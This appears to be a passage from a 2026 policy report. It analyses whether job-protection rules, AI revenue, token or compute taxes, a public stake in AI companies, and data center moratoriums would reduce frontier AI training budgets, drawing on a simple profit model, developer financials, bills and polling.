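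The GM case suggests that a restriction on use is most likely to affect developers as well as users when the restricted market is large, the research is done locally and no other buyers replace those lost. Suppose a new seed costs €100 million to develop and, before subtracting that cost, would earn €60 million in Europe and €70 million elsewhere. The company would develop the seed if both markets were open, but not if Europe closed. If the seed would earn €120 million elsewhere, the company would develop it even without Europe. It may still move its laboratory closer to the remaining customers, which would reduce research in Europe but hardly change the world total.

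BASF's projects fit this reasoning. The company dropped a potato that was meant for European fields and had no replacement market, but it continued work on crops for other continents from another location. Port automation meets the conditions less well, since equipment makers can sell abroad and the East Coast contract still permits much of what they sell. If patenting really slowed after the Swing riots, it may be partly because rural machine builders sold locally and could not easily replace frightened customers with distant ones.

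The largest difference is that a few firms carry out frontier AI training at a few visible sites. Threshing machines stood in barns across hundreds of parishes, and rioters had to find them one at a time. A government that wants to limit training has far fewer places to inspect. In this respect AI is closer to the record industry of 1942, when three companies dominated and one union could stop most of their new recordings.

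But the musicians could withhold something the companies needed. Call center agents have less leverage because they do not train the phone company's model, and developers already hold huge amounts of text, much as the record companies held stocks of recordings. Developers' own engineers have more leverage, if they act together.

Concentration also makes lost sales a less reliable way to reduce training. Unlike a potato developed for European fields, a model can be used in many countries and occupations. If one country's call centers stop buying it, the developer can still sell it to law firms, programmers and call centers elsewhere. Whether training shrinks depends on how much revenue remains.

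These cases cannot show how often anger over jobs affects a technology's development. Historians remember the Luddites and Petrillo because their fights were dramatic, and this report includes the GM case because research fell. A technology that inventors abandoned early because they expected trouble with workers may have left no record. Five cases would be too few to estimate the rate well even if they were chosen at random. If workers' campaigns stopped development 45 percent of the time, a random sample of five would still include no such case about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

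## How use restrictions and taxes could shrink training budgets

A developer can obey every workplace law in California without changing a training run. But much of the money for training comes from employers who buy AI, or from investors who expect them to, so a rule that keeps employers from buying could lead the developer to train less. This possibility is the main challenge to the premise that remedies for lost jobs don't affect training.

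Sterri and Skjelbred also rely on the link between AI revenue and training budgets when they defend their plan for a research ban. Critics could object that a backlash over jobs would come too late, since developers may build dangerous models long before employers have adopted enough AI to cause mass unemployment. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that such models require enormous investments, and that investors want a valid business case. Developers therefore probably have to launch a product, show that it earns money, and then raise more for the next model. On this view, widespread automation would come before the most dangerous models.

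A law against the automation would therefore also interrupt the funding, unless investors expected the law to be repealed or the money came from somewhere the law doesn't reach.

### What developers earn and spend

The best figures come from Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for its public share sale. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) used the prospectus's half-year accounts, which are normally unaudited, to estimate how the company divides its compute. For OpenAI, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) relies on press reports of cloud spending, also unaudited, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the approximate split of compute.

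| Developer and period | Revenue | Compute | Research, training and internal use | Serving paying customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $1.16 billion | $2.33 billion | At least $1.20 billion | $1.02 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | $8.95 billion | At least $5.93 billion | $2.38 billion |
| OpenAI, 2025 | – | $16.3 billion | About half | About half |

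At least 66 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in early 2026 went to research, training and internal use, and at most 27 percent to paying customers. The rest went to free access to its Claude models. OpenAI's split has moved in the other direction. In 2024, it spent about $3 billion on training, $1 billion on research and $1.8 billion on inference, according to reports collected by Epoch AI.

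Anthropic's sales now cover far more of its spending than they used to. In the first half of 2026, it kept an estimated 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying the cost of serving customers, up from 12 cents a year earlier. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026), it had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter and spent about $5 billion on compute, but made an operating loss of $567 million. By the end of October, its annualised revenue had reached $81 billion.

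In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Epoch AI finds that most of this spending goes to other work, including experiments. A developer with a smaller budget could therefore protect its largest run by cutting experiments. Its budget and the compute it uses for final training can also move in opposite directions. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training than for the earlier GPT-4.5's, while its projected research and training budget rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Scaling up GPT-5's training would have taken longer, and OpenAI probably chose an earlier release because of competition.

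### How lost sales affect the best training budget

A simple model gives a sense of how much lost sales could matter. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose a developer spends T on training, including research, and earns revenue of A·T^b. A represents the size of the market. The exponent b, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly revenue responds to training. If b is 0.5, the developer has to quadruple its training to double its revenue. Ignoring the cost of serving customers, profit is:

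A·T^b − T

The developer should raise T until the last dollar of training brings in exactly one dollar of revenue. That happens when A·b·T^(b−1) = 1, so the best budget is:

T = (A·b)^(1/(1−b))

If a use restriction removes a share s of the market, A falls to A·(1−s), and the best T is multiplied by (1−s)^(1/(1−b)). With b = 0.5, A = 20 and money in billions of dollars, the developer spends $100 billion on training and earns $200 billion in revenue. Losing 10 percent of the market lowers A to 18 and the best budget to $81 billion, a cut of 19 percent. Losing half the market lowers the budget to $25 billion, a cut of 75 percent. Training falls by more than the market does because the last dollars spent on training barely earned back their cost.

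Growth in training compute can make up for such cuts quite quickly. The table shows how many months of growth would reverse each cut, assuming that compute grows fivefold a year.

| b | Cut in T if the developer loses 10% of the market | Months of growth | Cut in T if it loses half | Months of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 13% | 1.0 | 60% | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 19% | 1.6 | 75% | 10.3 |
| 0.75 | 34% | 3.1 | 94% | 20.7 |

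Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025. At that rate, and with b at 0.5, the cuts equal 1.8 and 12 months of growth, so a developer that permanently lost half its customers would run about a year behind its earlier path. The delay is substantial, comparable to a pause that some safety advocates would welcome, but training would keep growing afterwards.

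Nobody has measured b, but it can be roughly checked because the best training budget in the model equals b times revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent 36 percent of its revenue on compute for research, training and internal use. That spending was 43 percent of the revenue left after serving costs, and 55 percent of what was left after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. A value of b near 0.5 is plausible for that period. A year earlier, compute for the same uses cost more than the company's entire revenue. The model cannot explain this because it leaves out spending aimed at future sales.

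Competition could make the effect smaller. If training mostly helps developers take customers from rivals, they are competing for a market of fixed size, and in the standard economic model of such contests they spend in proportion to that size. Losing 10 percent of the market would then reduce training spending by 10 percent, not 19.

Fixed costs could make the reduction in training budgets larger. In the example with b = 0.5, a developer's profit falls from $100 billion to $25 billion when it loses half its market. If it also had another $30 billion in fixed costs, it would do better to leave the business. Sterri and Skjelbred describe this as the money drying up.

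Most existing worker protections would shrink the AI market very little. If a person at the phone company must approve each disconnection, the software can still handle the call and prepare the recommendation, so the developer sells almost as much inference as before. A layoff notice requirement reduces sales only if it deters employers from automating. The premise that job protections may leave frontier training untouched holds up well for these laws, but it is weaker for bans that cover whole occupations and weaker still for taxes.

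### Profits, revenue and compute as tax bases

How an AI tax would affect training depends heavily on what is taxed. According to the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, lawmakers have considered taxing computing power, energy and windfall profits. Another option is to tax tokens, the small units of text, code or image that a model reads or writes. Many customers already pay by the token, as the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026) explains, so a token tax would be comparatively easy to calculate.

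The same model, with b = 0.5, gives these results.

| Tax | What the developer keeps | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Profits tax at rate t, with all training costs deductible | (1−t)·(A·T^b − T) | None |
| 10% tax on revenue or token sales | 0.9·A·T^b − T | Falls 19% |
| 10% tax on compute | A·T^b − 1.1·T | Compute bought falls 17% |

The profits tax takes the same fraction of every possible profit, so it doesn't change which budget is best. A revenue tax works like a loss of customers, because the developer pays the full cost of training but keeps only 90 percent of its revenue. A 10 percent compute tax raises the cost of training directly. It divides the most profitable compute purchase by 1.1², or 1.21, a reduction of about 17 percent.

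A revenue tax is harsher once serving costs are counted, because the developer still has to serve the sales it is taxed on. When it loses a customer, it saves the cost of serving that customer. If a developer keeps 85 percent of revenue after serving costs, a 10 percent revenue tax takes nearly 12 percent of its margin and cuts training by about 22 percent. In early 2025, when Anthropic kept only 12 percent, such a tax would have taken most of its margin. Developers can pass some of the tax on to employers through higher prices, which would make the cut in training smaller.

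The profits tax is harmless to training only if the government also shares the losses. Suppose a run costs $10 billion and has an even chance of earning $24 billion or nothing. The expected profit is $2 billion. A 50 percent tax that refunds half of any loss leaves an expected profit of $1 billion, so the run still goes ahead. Without the refund, the developer keeps $7 billion if the run succeeds and loses $10 billion if it fails, an expected loss of $1.5 billion. A windfall tax that takes a share of large profits but refunds nothing on losses would therefore discourage the riskiest training.

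### A token tax and levies on data centers

In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar and two Democratic colleagues introduced a bill that would tax large AI companies to fund jobs. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the companies would pay on the value of the tokens they sell or on their AI revenue, whichever is higher. The money would fund a Work Protection Administration to create jobs in fields such as housing, child care and elder care. Two large public-sector unions, the American Federation of Teachers and AFSCME, support the bill.

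According to Fortune (2026), the rates would be 2 percent on tokens and 3 percent on transactions while unemployment is 5 percent or less, and would rise with unemployment. The lowest rates would probably apply, since official unemployment was 4.1 percent in October. In the model, a 3 percent revenue tax reduces training by about 6 percent, or two weeks of growth. That tax would raise at most about $2.4 billion a year from Anthropic at October's revenue.

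This bill is unusual because its tax rate can rise without a new vote in Congress. If AI caused mass unemployment, developers would owe more tax, which would put more pressure on training budgets. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts that real job losses would lead to demands for far heavier taxes than AI companies have proposed and for halts to AI use in particular sectors. In the model, a 30 percent revenue tax, ten times Casar's starting rate, would cut training by 51 percent, equal to about five months of growth.

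Casar wrote in The American Prospect that an AI tax should slow job loss and pay for a jobs program, which are different aims from limiting frontier models. The case still contradicts a strict version of the deployment argument, because unions have endorsed a form of compensation that would make training less profitable. However, the effect at the starting rates is too small to matter much.

Levies on data centers work more like the compute tax. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed limiting tax benefits for new data centers and adding an excise tax, with some of the money going to workers displaced by AI. Fortune also reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren wants to tax AI companies partly according to the energy their data centers use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so data center owners might pay such a levy first and then raise rents when contracts allow.

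A levy reduces training more when it covers more of the cost of compute. If a levy raised the whole cost by 5 percent, a developer with b at 0.5 would buy about 9 percent less compute for training. If electricity made up a tenth of the cost, a 10 percent energy tax would raise the total by 1 percent and reduce the developer's purchases by 2 percent. Either levy would also raise the price of inference, so part of the effect would fall on the phone company's help desk.

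### A public stake in AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed taking shares from AI companies instead of money. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) would apply to AI businesses with more than $200 million in yearly receipts, including developers of models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. Each company would issue new shares to a public fund until the fund owned half the company. According to Thomson Reuters, Sanders called this a "one-time" tax on stock, but the bill would require a company that later issued more shares to give the fund an equal number.

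Under that clause, the effect on training depends on how the company pays for it. If the company uses its own revenue, the fund and the private owners split the cost and the return equally. This is a 50 percent profits tax with full deduction, so the best training budget stays the same.

If the company sells new shares to pay for training, private investors provide all the money and the fund receives half of the return. A training run that costs $10 billion then has to add $20 billion to the company's value before private owners break even. In the model, this has the same effect as a 50 percent revenue tax, which reduces share-funded training by 75 percent. Companies would have a strong reason to borrow or use sales revenue instead. The clause would have mattered in November 2026, when Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the public and another $26 billion in a private placement, according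 to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

The fund would also draw on the companies' cash. Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's market value each year, but the fund could not sell its shares. CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* reports that Sanders expects the money to come from dividends. At Anthropic's valuation of $1.1 trillion, before options and similar claims, a half stake is worth $550 billion, and 5 percent of that is $27.5 billion. Because the other shareholders own the other half, Anthropic would have to pay about $55 billion in total dividends for the fund to receive that much. This is roughly two-thirds of the company's annualised revenue in October. A developer that paid such dividends would have far less money for training.

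The fund's votes could affect training more directly. A commission would use the fund's shares to elect directors, who could put worker welfare and public safety ahead of the company's financial interests and press a developer to train less. Special voting shares would do little to prevent this. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of stock that gives its founders 50.1 percent of most shareholder votes, but Sanders's bill would take half of every class. However, the bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate the conduct of competing companies. That would probably rule out a joint slowdown, so a director at one developer would have to argue for a cut that rivals need not match.

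### Compute that developers have already bought

Developers commit to compute long before they know what customers will want, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains. Anthropic has promised to spend nearly $900 billion on compute, although some of that total depends on conditions such as delivery. Its largest contracts with Google and Amazon require minimum payments even if it leaves the chips idle, so a new restriction on AI use would not release it from those payments.

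In the short run, such a restriction could increase training. Anthropic treats its compute as one shared resource for training, research and serving customers. A sudden ban that halved its paid serving in the first half of 2026 would have freed about $1.2 billion of compute. Moving all of it to research and training would have raised spending on them by about 20 percent. Anthropic would have had less revenue to pay for the compute, but it had already contracted for it.

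More likely, other customers would have taken the spare capacity. Anthropic says demand for its models consistently exceeds the compute available. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. While other customers are waiting, a developer can replace at least some of the revenue it loses to a use restriction, though it may have to accept lower prices.

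Use restrictions and taxes would affect training mainly through the next round of contracts, because Anthropic bought the capacity behind its recent growth 12 to 18 months in advance. Its contract with SpaceXAI, which will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, is easier to leave. Anthropic can end it on 90 days' notice after the initial periods end in early 2027. If a restriction badly damaged Anthropic's expected sales, ending that contract would be an obvious way to save money.

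### Money that comes from elsewhere

A country's rules affect only the sales they cover. Suppose one country provides 40 percent of a developer's revenue and its restrictions eliminate a quarter of that. The developer loses 10 percent of its market and, in the model with b = 0.5, cuts its training budget by 19 percent. If sales abroad, originally the other 60 percent, later grow by about 17 percent, the original budget is worthwhile again. Similarly, seed companies kept developing genetically modified crops for other continents after Europe closed its market.

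Ordinary job-protection rules also don't cover military buyers. According to Fortune (2026), the US Department of War said in June 2026 that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models after a dispute over military use, and that it would buy from several providers. The dispute shifted the department's demand to other developers but did not end it. Military spending would have to be very large to replace most of a developer's commercial revenue, but a government that considered frontier AI essential to defence could decide to pay for training itself.

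Google or Meta could pay for training out of advertising profits while AI sales were weak. By Epoch AI's median estimates, Google DeepMind and Meta's frontier lab together used about 42 percent of the compute of the five leading developers at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the two companies own about a third of the world's AI compute, which they also use for cloud services and other business. Sanders's bill would make it harder to fund training from advertising, because it would require companies to separate their AI businesses from the rest.

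Independent developers have wealthy backers too. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Amazon took part in Anthropic's $26 billion private placement, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). Several of these companies also sell chips or cloud services to Anthropic, so they have reasons besides the return on their shares to want its training to continue.

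Ordinary investors may expect that restrictions will not last. Suppose a ban would remove half of a developer's market, but investors see a 60 percent chance that a new government will repeal it before the next model goes on sale. The expected loss is then 20 percent of the market (0.5 × 0.4), and the best training budget falls by 36 percent, instead of the 75 percent it would fall if the ban were certain to last. Investors could therefore keep paying for research during a ban, as Sterri and Skjelbred predict, and still insist on a business case. A restriction would have little effect on training if nobody expected it to survive the next election, but one that investors expected to be permanent could have a large effect even before it came into force.

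### Internal deployment

Restrictions on outside employers may not cover AI developers' internal use of their own models, and that use generates no sales revenue to tax. Developers can use these models to improve training by having them write training code, design experiments and analyse results.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to "close the loop", meaning that AI would increasingly improve AI. He says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The prospectus doesn't disclose how much compute Anthropic uses internally.

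In the model, AI researchers inside the company could offset a restriction by making each training dollar achieve more. If they make each dollar achieve q times as much and the developer loses a share s of the market, its effective training (what the budget achieves) changes by a factor of ((1−s)·q)^(1/(1−b)). It returns to its earlier level when q = 1/(1−s), whatever the value of b. An 11 percent gain in research productivity therefore makes up for a 10 percent loss of market, and a doubling makes up for the loss of half. Some of these gains might have come anyway, in which case the restriction would still leave training below where it would have been.

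A government could close part of the gap. A compute tax applies whether the chips serve a bank or the developer's own researchers. A token tax might also apply to both, depending on its wording. Casar's office describes a tax on tokens that companies sell, whereas PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* summarises the same tax as one on the market value of tokens processed, with exemptions for some research. A tax on all processed tokens could cover a developer's internal work, but a broad research exemption would exempt much of the work that matters for training. A use restriction would have to list AI research as a regulated use, which goes well beyond protecting call center agents.

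Internal deployment still costs money and earns nothing until the developer sells something. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before its share sale, according to Mowshowitz, and the sale and private placement added about $105 billion before fees. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity. With no customers, the company could pay for those contracts for a little over two years, or about three and a half if it ended the one with SpaceXAI. Staff and other costs would shorten both periods. After that, it would need investors who believed it would eventually be allowed to sell what it had built.

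## Data center moratoriums and their effect on training

A data center moratorium could leave even a developer with years of cash nowhere to install its chips, regardless of what the law lets its customers do with a finished model. Moratoriums are also popular, and the best-known federal proposal would keep one in place until Congress protects workers from displacement. They are therefore the strongest counterexample to the deployment argument. How much they weaken it depends on whether fear for jobs explains their popularity and how much a halt to construction would slow training.

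### A bill that ties jobs to compute

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 4214 in March (U.S. Senate, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, in June with nine cosponsors (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). LegiScan lists the two bills as the same and shows no action on either since its referral to committee (*Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

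The bill defines an AI data center as a set of buildings and equipment on connected land, with one owner or operator, that meets either of two tests. The first is that the site develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill leaves undefined. The second is that the site can draw more than 20 megawatts and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid. A thousand 20-kilowatt racks would use 20 megawatts, not counting cooling.

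An inspector could apply the physical test without knowing what the chips compute. But the test would also cover a large weather-forecasting site with dense racks. Neither test distinguishes training from inference.

Construction or upgrading of these sites "may not commence or proceed". The word "proceed" would stop half-built data centers as well as planned ones, and the ban on upgrading would apply to sites that already operate. The moratorium would last until Congress had passed laws that ensure:

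- federal approval of AI products before release
- policies to prevent job displacement due to AI, and a public share in the wealth of AI companies
- for any data center built or upgraded later, no increase in consumers' bills, no harm to the climate or environment, consent from affected communities, no government subsidy, and union jobs with strong labor standards

One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly.

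A separate clause would stop developers from moving abroad. The Secretary of Commerce would have to prohibit exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers, or for training or deploying AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), this would end a race among countries to be the first to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs. The announcement also describes slowing AI development as an aim.

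Jobs are prominent in the bill's findings too. Six of the ten warnings they list from technology and business leaders concern AI doing people's work, and only one concerns a data center's electricity use. When the sponsors presented the bill, Ocasio-Cortez blamed AI for more than 54,000 layoffs in the previous year, as Noor reported in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*.

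The bill therefore makes additional compute depend on whether Congress meets a demand about jobs. If Congress did nothing for the phone company's agents, the developer could not expand the sites where it trains its next model. The bill shows that politicians who want to protect jobs sometimes try to restrict training.

The displacement clause would only weakly bind Congress. Read literally, it requires a guarantee that AI displaces nobody, which no policy could provide, so Congress would have to decide for itself when its laws were good enough. A later Congress could also repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, so the clause would matter only while enough legislators insisted on it.

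### Bills, water and jobs in the polls

Two legislators' reasons for a bill may differ from the public's reasons for supporting it. Most polls ask about a data center near the respondent's home, and opposition is very high. In March, Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* found 71 percent of Americans against one in their area, compared with 53 percent against a nuclear plant. When Gallup asked people in a follow-up survey to explain their position in their own words, half of opponents mentioned excessive use of resources such as water and energy. About a fifth mentioned quality of life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills. Jobs were mainly a reason to want a data center, mentioned by 55 percent of supporters.

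Other polls show a similar pattern. *How Americans view data centers' impact in key areas* (Gramlich, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 8,512 adults. For *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), Verasight asked people what would be on their minds if a developer proposed a data center nearby. An article by survey researchers in TPM, *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, reports open-ended answers from August. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) describes an October survey of registered voters that TrueDot.ai conducted and OpenAI paid for.

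| Survey | Prices or bills | Environment or water | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gramlich and colleagues: effect is mostly bad | 38% | 39% | 15% (25% say mostly good) |
| Verasight: would be on my mind | 59% | 50% | 27% (more local jobs) |
| TPM: concerns in own words | 10% | 28% | No separate figure |
| TrueDot, in Lundry: worry about data centers | 23% | 13% (water) | No separate figure |

These surveys provide little evidence about displacement because they include few questions about it. "Local jobs" means work building and running the data center, not the call center jobs that models housed there might replace. People who fear those losses may be among the 15 percent in TrueDot's survey who named AI harms, or the 13 percent in the August survey who expressed distrust of AI. But even if all of them meant job loss, it would still rank below bills in the first survey and the environment in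 the second.

Gallup also found no meaningful difference in opposition by education or income. If fear of replacement were the main motive, office workers with degrees would probably oppose data centers more than most manual workers do, because they are more exposed to today's AI. Opposition to a local data center varied much more with worry about the environment, from 52 percent among people who weren't worried to 78 percent among those who were. For worry about affordable energy, the figures were 65 and 73 percent, which suggests that electricity bills explain less of the opposition than campaign speeches imply.

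Local disputes are mostly about land and resources too. Caltech attributes Amazon's withdrawal from Project Blue, near Tucson, to concern over water use for cooling, and describes a similar outcome for Project Flo in Indiana. In Wilmington, Ohio, residents fought the rezoning of about 546 acres of rural land, even after the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed. Some of the anger is about who gets to decide. In TrueDot's survey, 28 percent said politicians not listening had affected their vote, more than the 23 percent who cited data centers themselves.

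Fear of job loss still contributes to opposition to data centers. Representative Greg Landsman says residents of his Ohio district worry about both utility bills and losing jobs to AI (Saxena, *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*, 2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that voters who think AI does more harm than good oppose local data centers, while those who expect it to help society are more open to them. Data centers are among the few parts of the AI industry that people can see, so they may attract resentment over layoffs. But the correlation CBS News reports would also appear if people disliked AI because of fake images or its effect on children.

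### Construction workers and office workers

The people who build data centers have a strong interest in building more. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) describes blue-collar and white-collar workers as increasingly on opposite sides. Union members make up about a third of the labor in data center construction, according to the Prindle Institute (2026), and electricians have benefited greatly from the boom. A moratorium would cost electricians wages this year, but it would help call center agents only if it delayed a model that might otherwise have replaced them.

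This conflict divides the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions. One of its biggest members, North America's Building Trades Unions, is among the most vocal supporters of data centers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). Levy's *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (2026) describes construction unions siding with technology companies against local opponents. Some of these unions are threatening to withhold campaign support from politicians who oppose projects, according to Business Report's *Data centers face backlash, but unions are fighting for the jobs*.

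Sanders's bill offers construction workers union jobs at any data center built after the moratorium. That is a poor exchange for them, since the bill would halt work at their current sites and let construction resume only after Congress had passed several laws that are difficult to pass.

Jacobin suggests that the building trades should instead use the companies' need for allies to demand safety, job protection and a share of the profits. Such a deal would resemble the one West Coast dockworkers made in 1960. Construction would continue, some workers would gain protection, and the developer would get its compute. The deployment argument predicts this kind of outcome.

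### State pauses and their exceptions

Temporary bans on data centers began in towns and counties. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year ban in August 2025, and by March 2026 legislators in at least 11 states had introduced bills, according to KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026). Commissioners in Hood County, Texas, rejected a ban after a state senator threatened legal action and told them they lacked the authority.

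Maine's legislature passed a statewide data center freeze, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April. In July, New York became the first state to impose one when Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year pause on state permits for new data centers that use 50 megawatts or more, according to Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026). Developers whose applications the state had already deemed complete can still get permits. The order's reasons, as summarised in National Law Review's *People vs. Machines II* (2026), include demand on the grid, water, air quality and the risk that households will pay for infrastructure built for data centers, but not job displacement.

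Hochul chose this narrower order over a bill covering data centers above 20 megawatts, which the legislature had passed in June. In early December, Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* that the bill was on its way to the governor.

Texas Governor Greg Abbott suspended data center approvals during his re-election campaign, when the state's grid operator was considering requests for 474 gigawatts of power. But Hawking (2026), in *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition*, reports that an automated system continued issuing permits for a month, covering 17 data centers, before the state suspended those too. Abbott lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who had called his moratorium a scam and promised a real one. In November his office told regulators to resume approvals, and they soon approved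 a $24 billion data center for SpaceX, whose AI business rents compute to Anthropic. Hinojosa takes office in January, so developers have about two months to obtain approvals before any new pause.

New Mexico may be the next state to adopt a moratorium. Governor-elect Deb Haaland has promised to pause new large projects on her first day, and legislators are discussing a moratorium of perhaps 18 months, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). The pause would probably not affect Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre campus in the state that will supply compute to Oracle and OpenAI, even though many residents' anger began with that project.

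Each of these pauses applies to only one state. Digital Realty, a data center operator, told Reuters that New York's order would push investment elsewhere. A developer can train its next model in New York or Ohio, and it makes no difference to a call center agent in Buffalo which of those states the phone company's software runs in.

### What the midterms showed

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centers, and supporters of restrictions won 46, by Lundry's count. Other counts are slightly lower because they include fewer measures. Supporters of restrictions cast 73 percent of the roughly 260,000 votes. In Maine, where the governor had vetoed a freeze, voters passed all seven moratoriums or pauses on their local ballots.

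The size of the majority depended on what the ballot described. The restricting side averaged 81 percent on advisory questions about whether voters wanted data centers at all, but 51 percent on procedural rules that did not mention data centers. Voters are also more likely to oppose a data center in their own town than data centers in general. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split 40 to 40 on data centers nationally, but 65 percent opposed one in their own town.

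These results are good evidence about particular communities but weak evidence about the country, because places where a project had already caused a fight were probably more likely to hold a vote. National surveys show that opposition crosses party lines. In the CBS exit poll, 87 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans opposed a data center in their community. *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026), from the partisan outlet American Journal News, cites an ABC News poll in which 66 percent opposed building more anywhere in the United States. This is closer to support for a national halt, but people who oppose more building may not want Congress to forbid it.

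It is much less clear whether data centers decided many votes for Congress. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, but 90 percent said the same about government corruption and 89 percent about the cost of living. In TrueDot's survey, only 3 percent named data centers as their most important issue. TrueDot also tested the effect of wording by splitting its sample at random. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced them at all, and only 33 percent said they had. OpenAI's funding is a reason for caution, but the random split makes this comparison hard to dismiss.

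Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) also mentions that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. Candidates may run such ads more often in difficult races, and if everyone opposes data centers, a candidate gains little by saying so. Researchers writing for TPM found that opponents of data centers leaned towards Democratic candidates even after accounting for party and ideology, but this is an association, and some voters may have adopted their party's view of data centers after choosing the party.

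Advocates drew bolder conclusions. Sanders wrote that a majority of Americans want a data center moratorium and that Democrats had no excuse for failing to deliver one. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, said data centers represent voters' fear of being replaced by AI, as well as rising energy prices, according to Nazzaro and Frazin in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Reason's columnist, who favors data centers, concluded that the electorate had punished Trump for praising them. Steinhauser's interpretation matters most for the deployment argument because it would make the local votes a protest against displacement by AI. The exit polls did not test it, and surveys of people's reasons mostly found other ones.

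### Congress after the election

Siegel and Portuondo reported in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (2026) that a moratorium had few supporters in Congress as recently as July. The most important supporter was Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Siegel reported his endorsement in June in *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium* (2026). H.R. 9442 is before the committee, which Pallone is in line to lead in January.

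Support has grown since the election. Senator Josh Hawley, the Republican sponsor of the bill on reporting AI layoffs, urged his party to act before it lost its majority, and his plans included a moratorium. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) lists possible partners. Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas, another Republican, had said in July that he would support local moratoriums. Hawley's own legislation on data centers, however, would require them to have their own power source so that other customers do not pay for it.

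On 17 November a group of House Democrats and members-elect called for a national moratorium at an event hosted by the environmental group Food & Water Watch. Representative Chellie Pingree cited energy prices, pressure on the grid, pollution, health and quality of life, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats next year, American Journal News reports, but supporters of a national data center moratorium will need far more votes. Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, and overriding a presidential veto takes 67 if every senator votes, along with two-thirds of the House. Trump supports rapid data center construction, so a national moratorium before 2029 would need either his signature or many Republican votes to override his veto.

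Legislation that would speed up construction has better prospects. The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act would overhaul federal permitting for major developments. Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, is promoting it, and the White House, congressional Republicans and some Democrats support it, according to ProPublica's *Democrats in Washington Move to Ban Data Centers on Public Lands*. More environmentally minded Democrats want Heinrich to wait for the new majority and negotiate a better deal. Environmental experts want faster permits for renewable power and transmission lines, but getting electricity sooner would also help anyone building a data center. Heinrich also wants to keep public land out of private hands, so a politician can oppose particular data centers while making it easier for the industry as a whole to expand.

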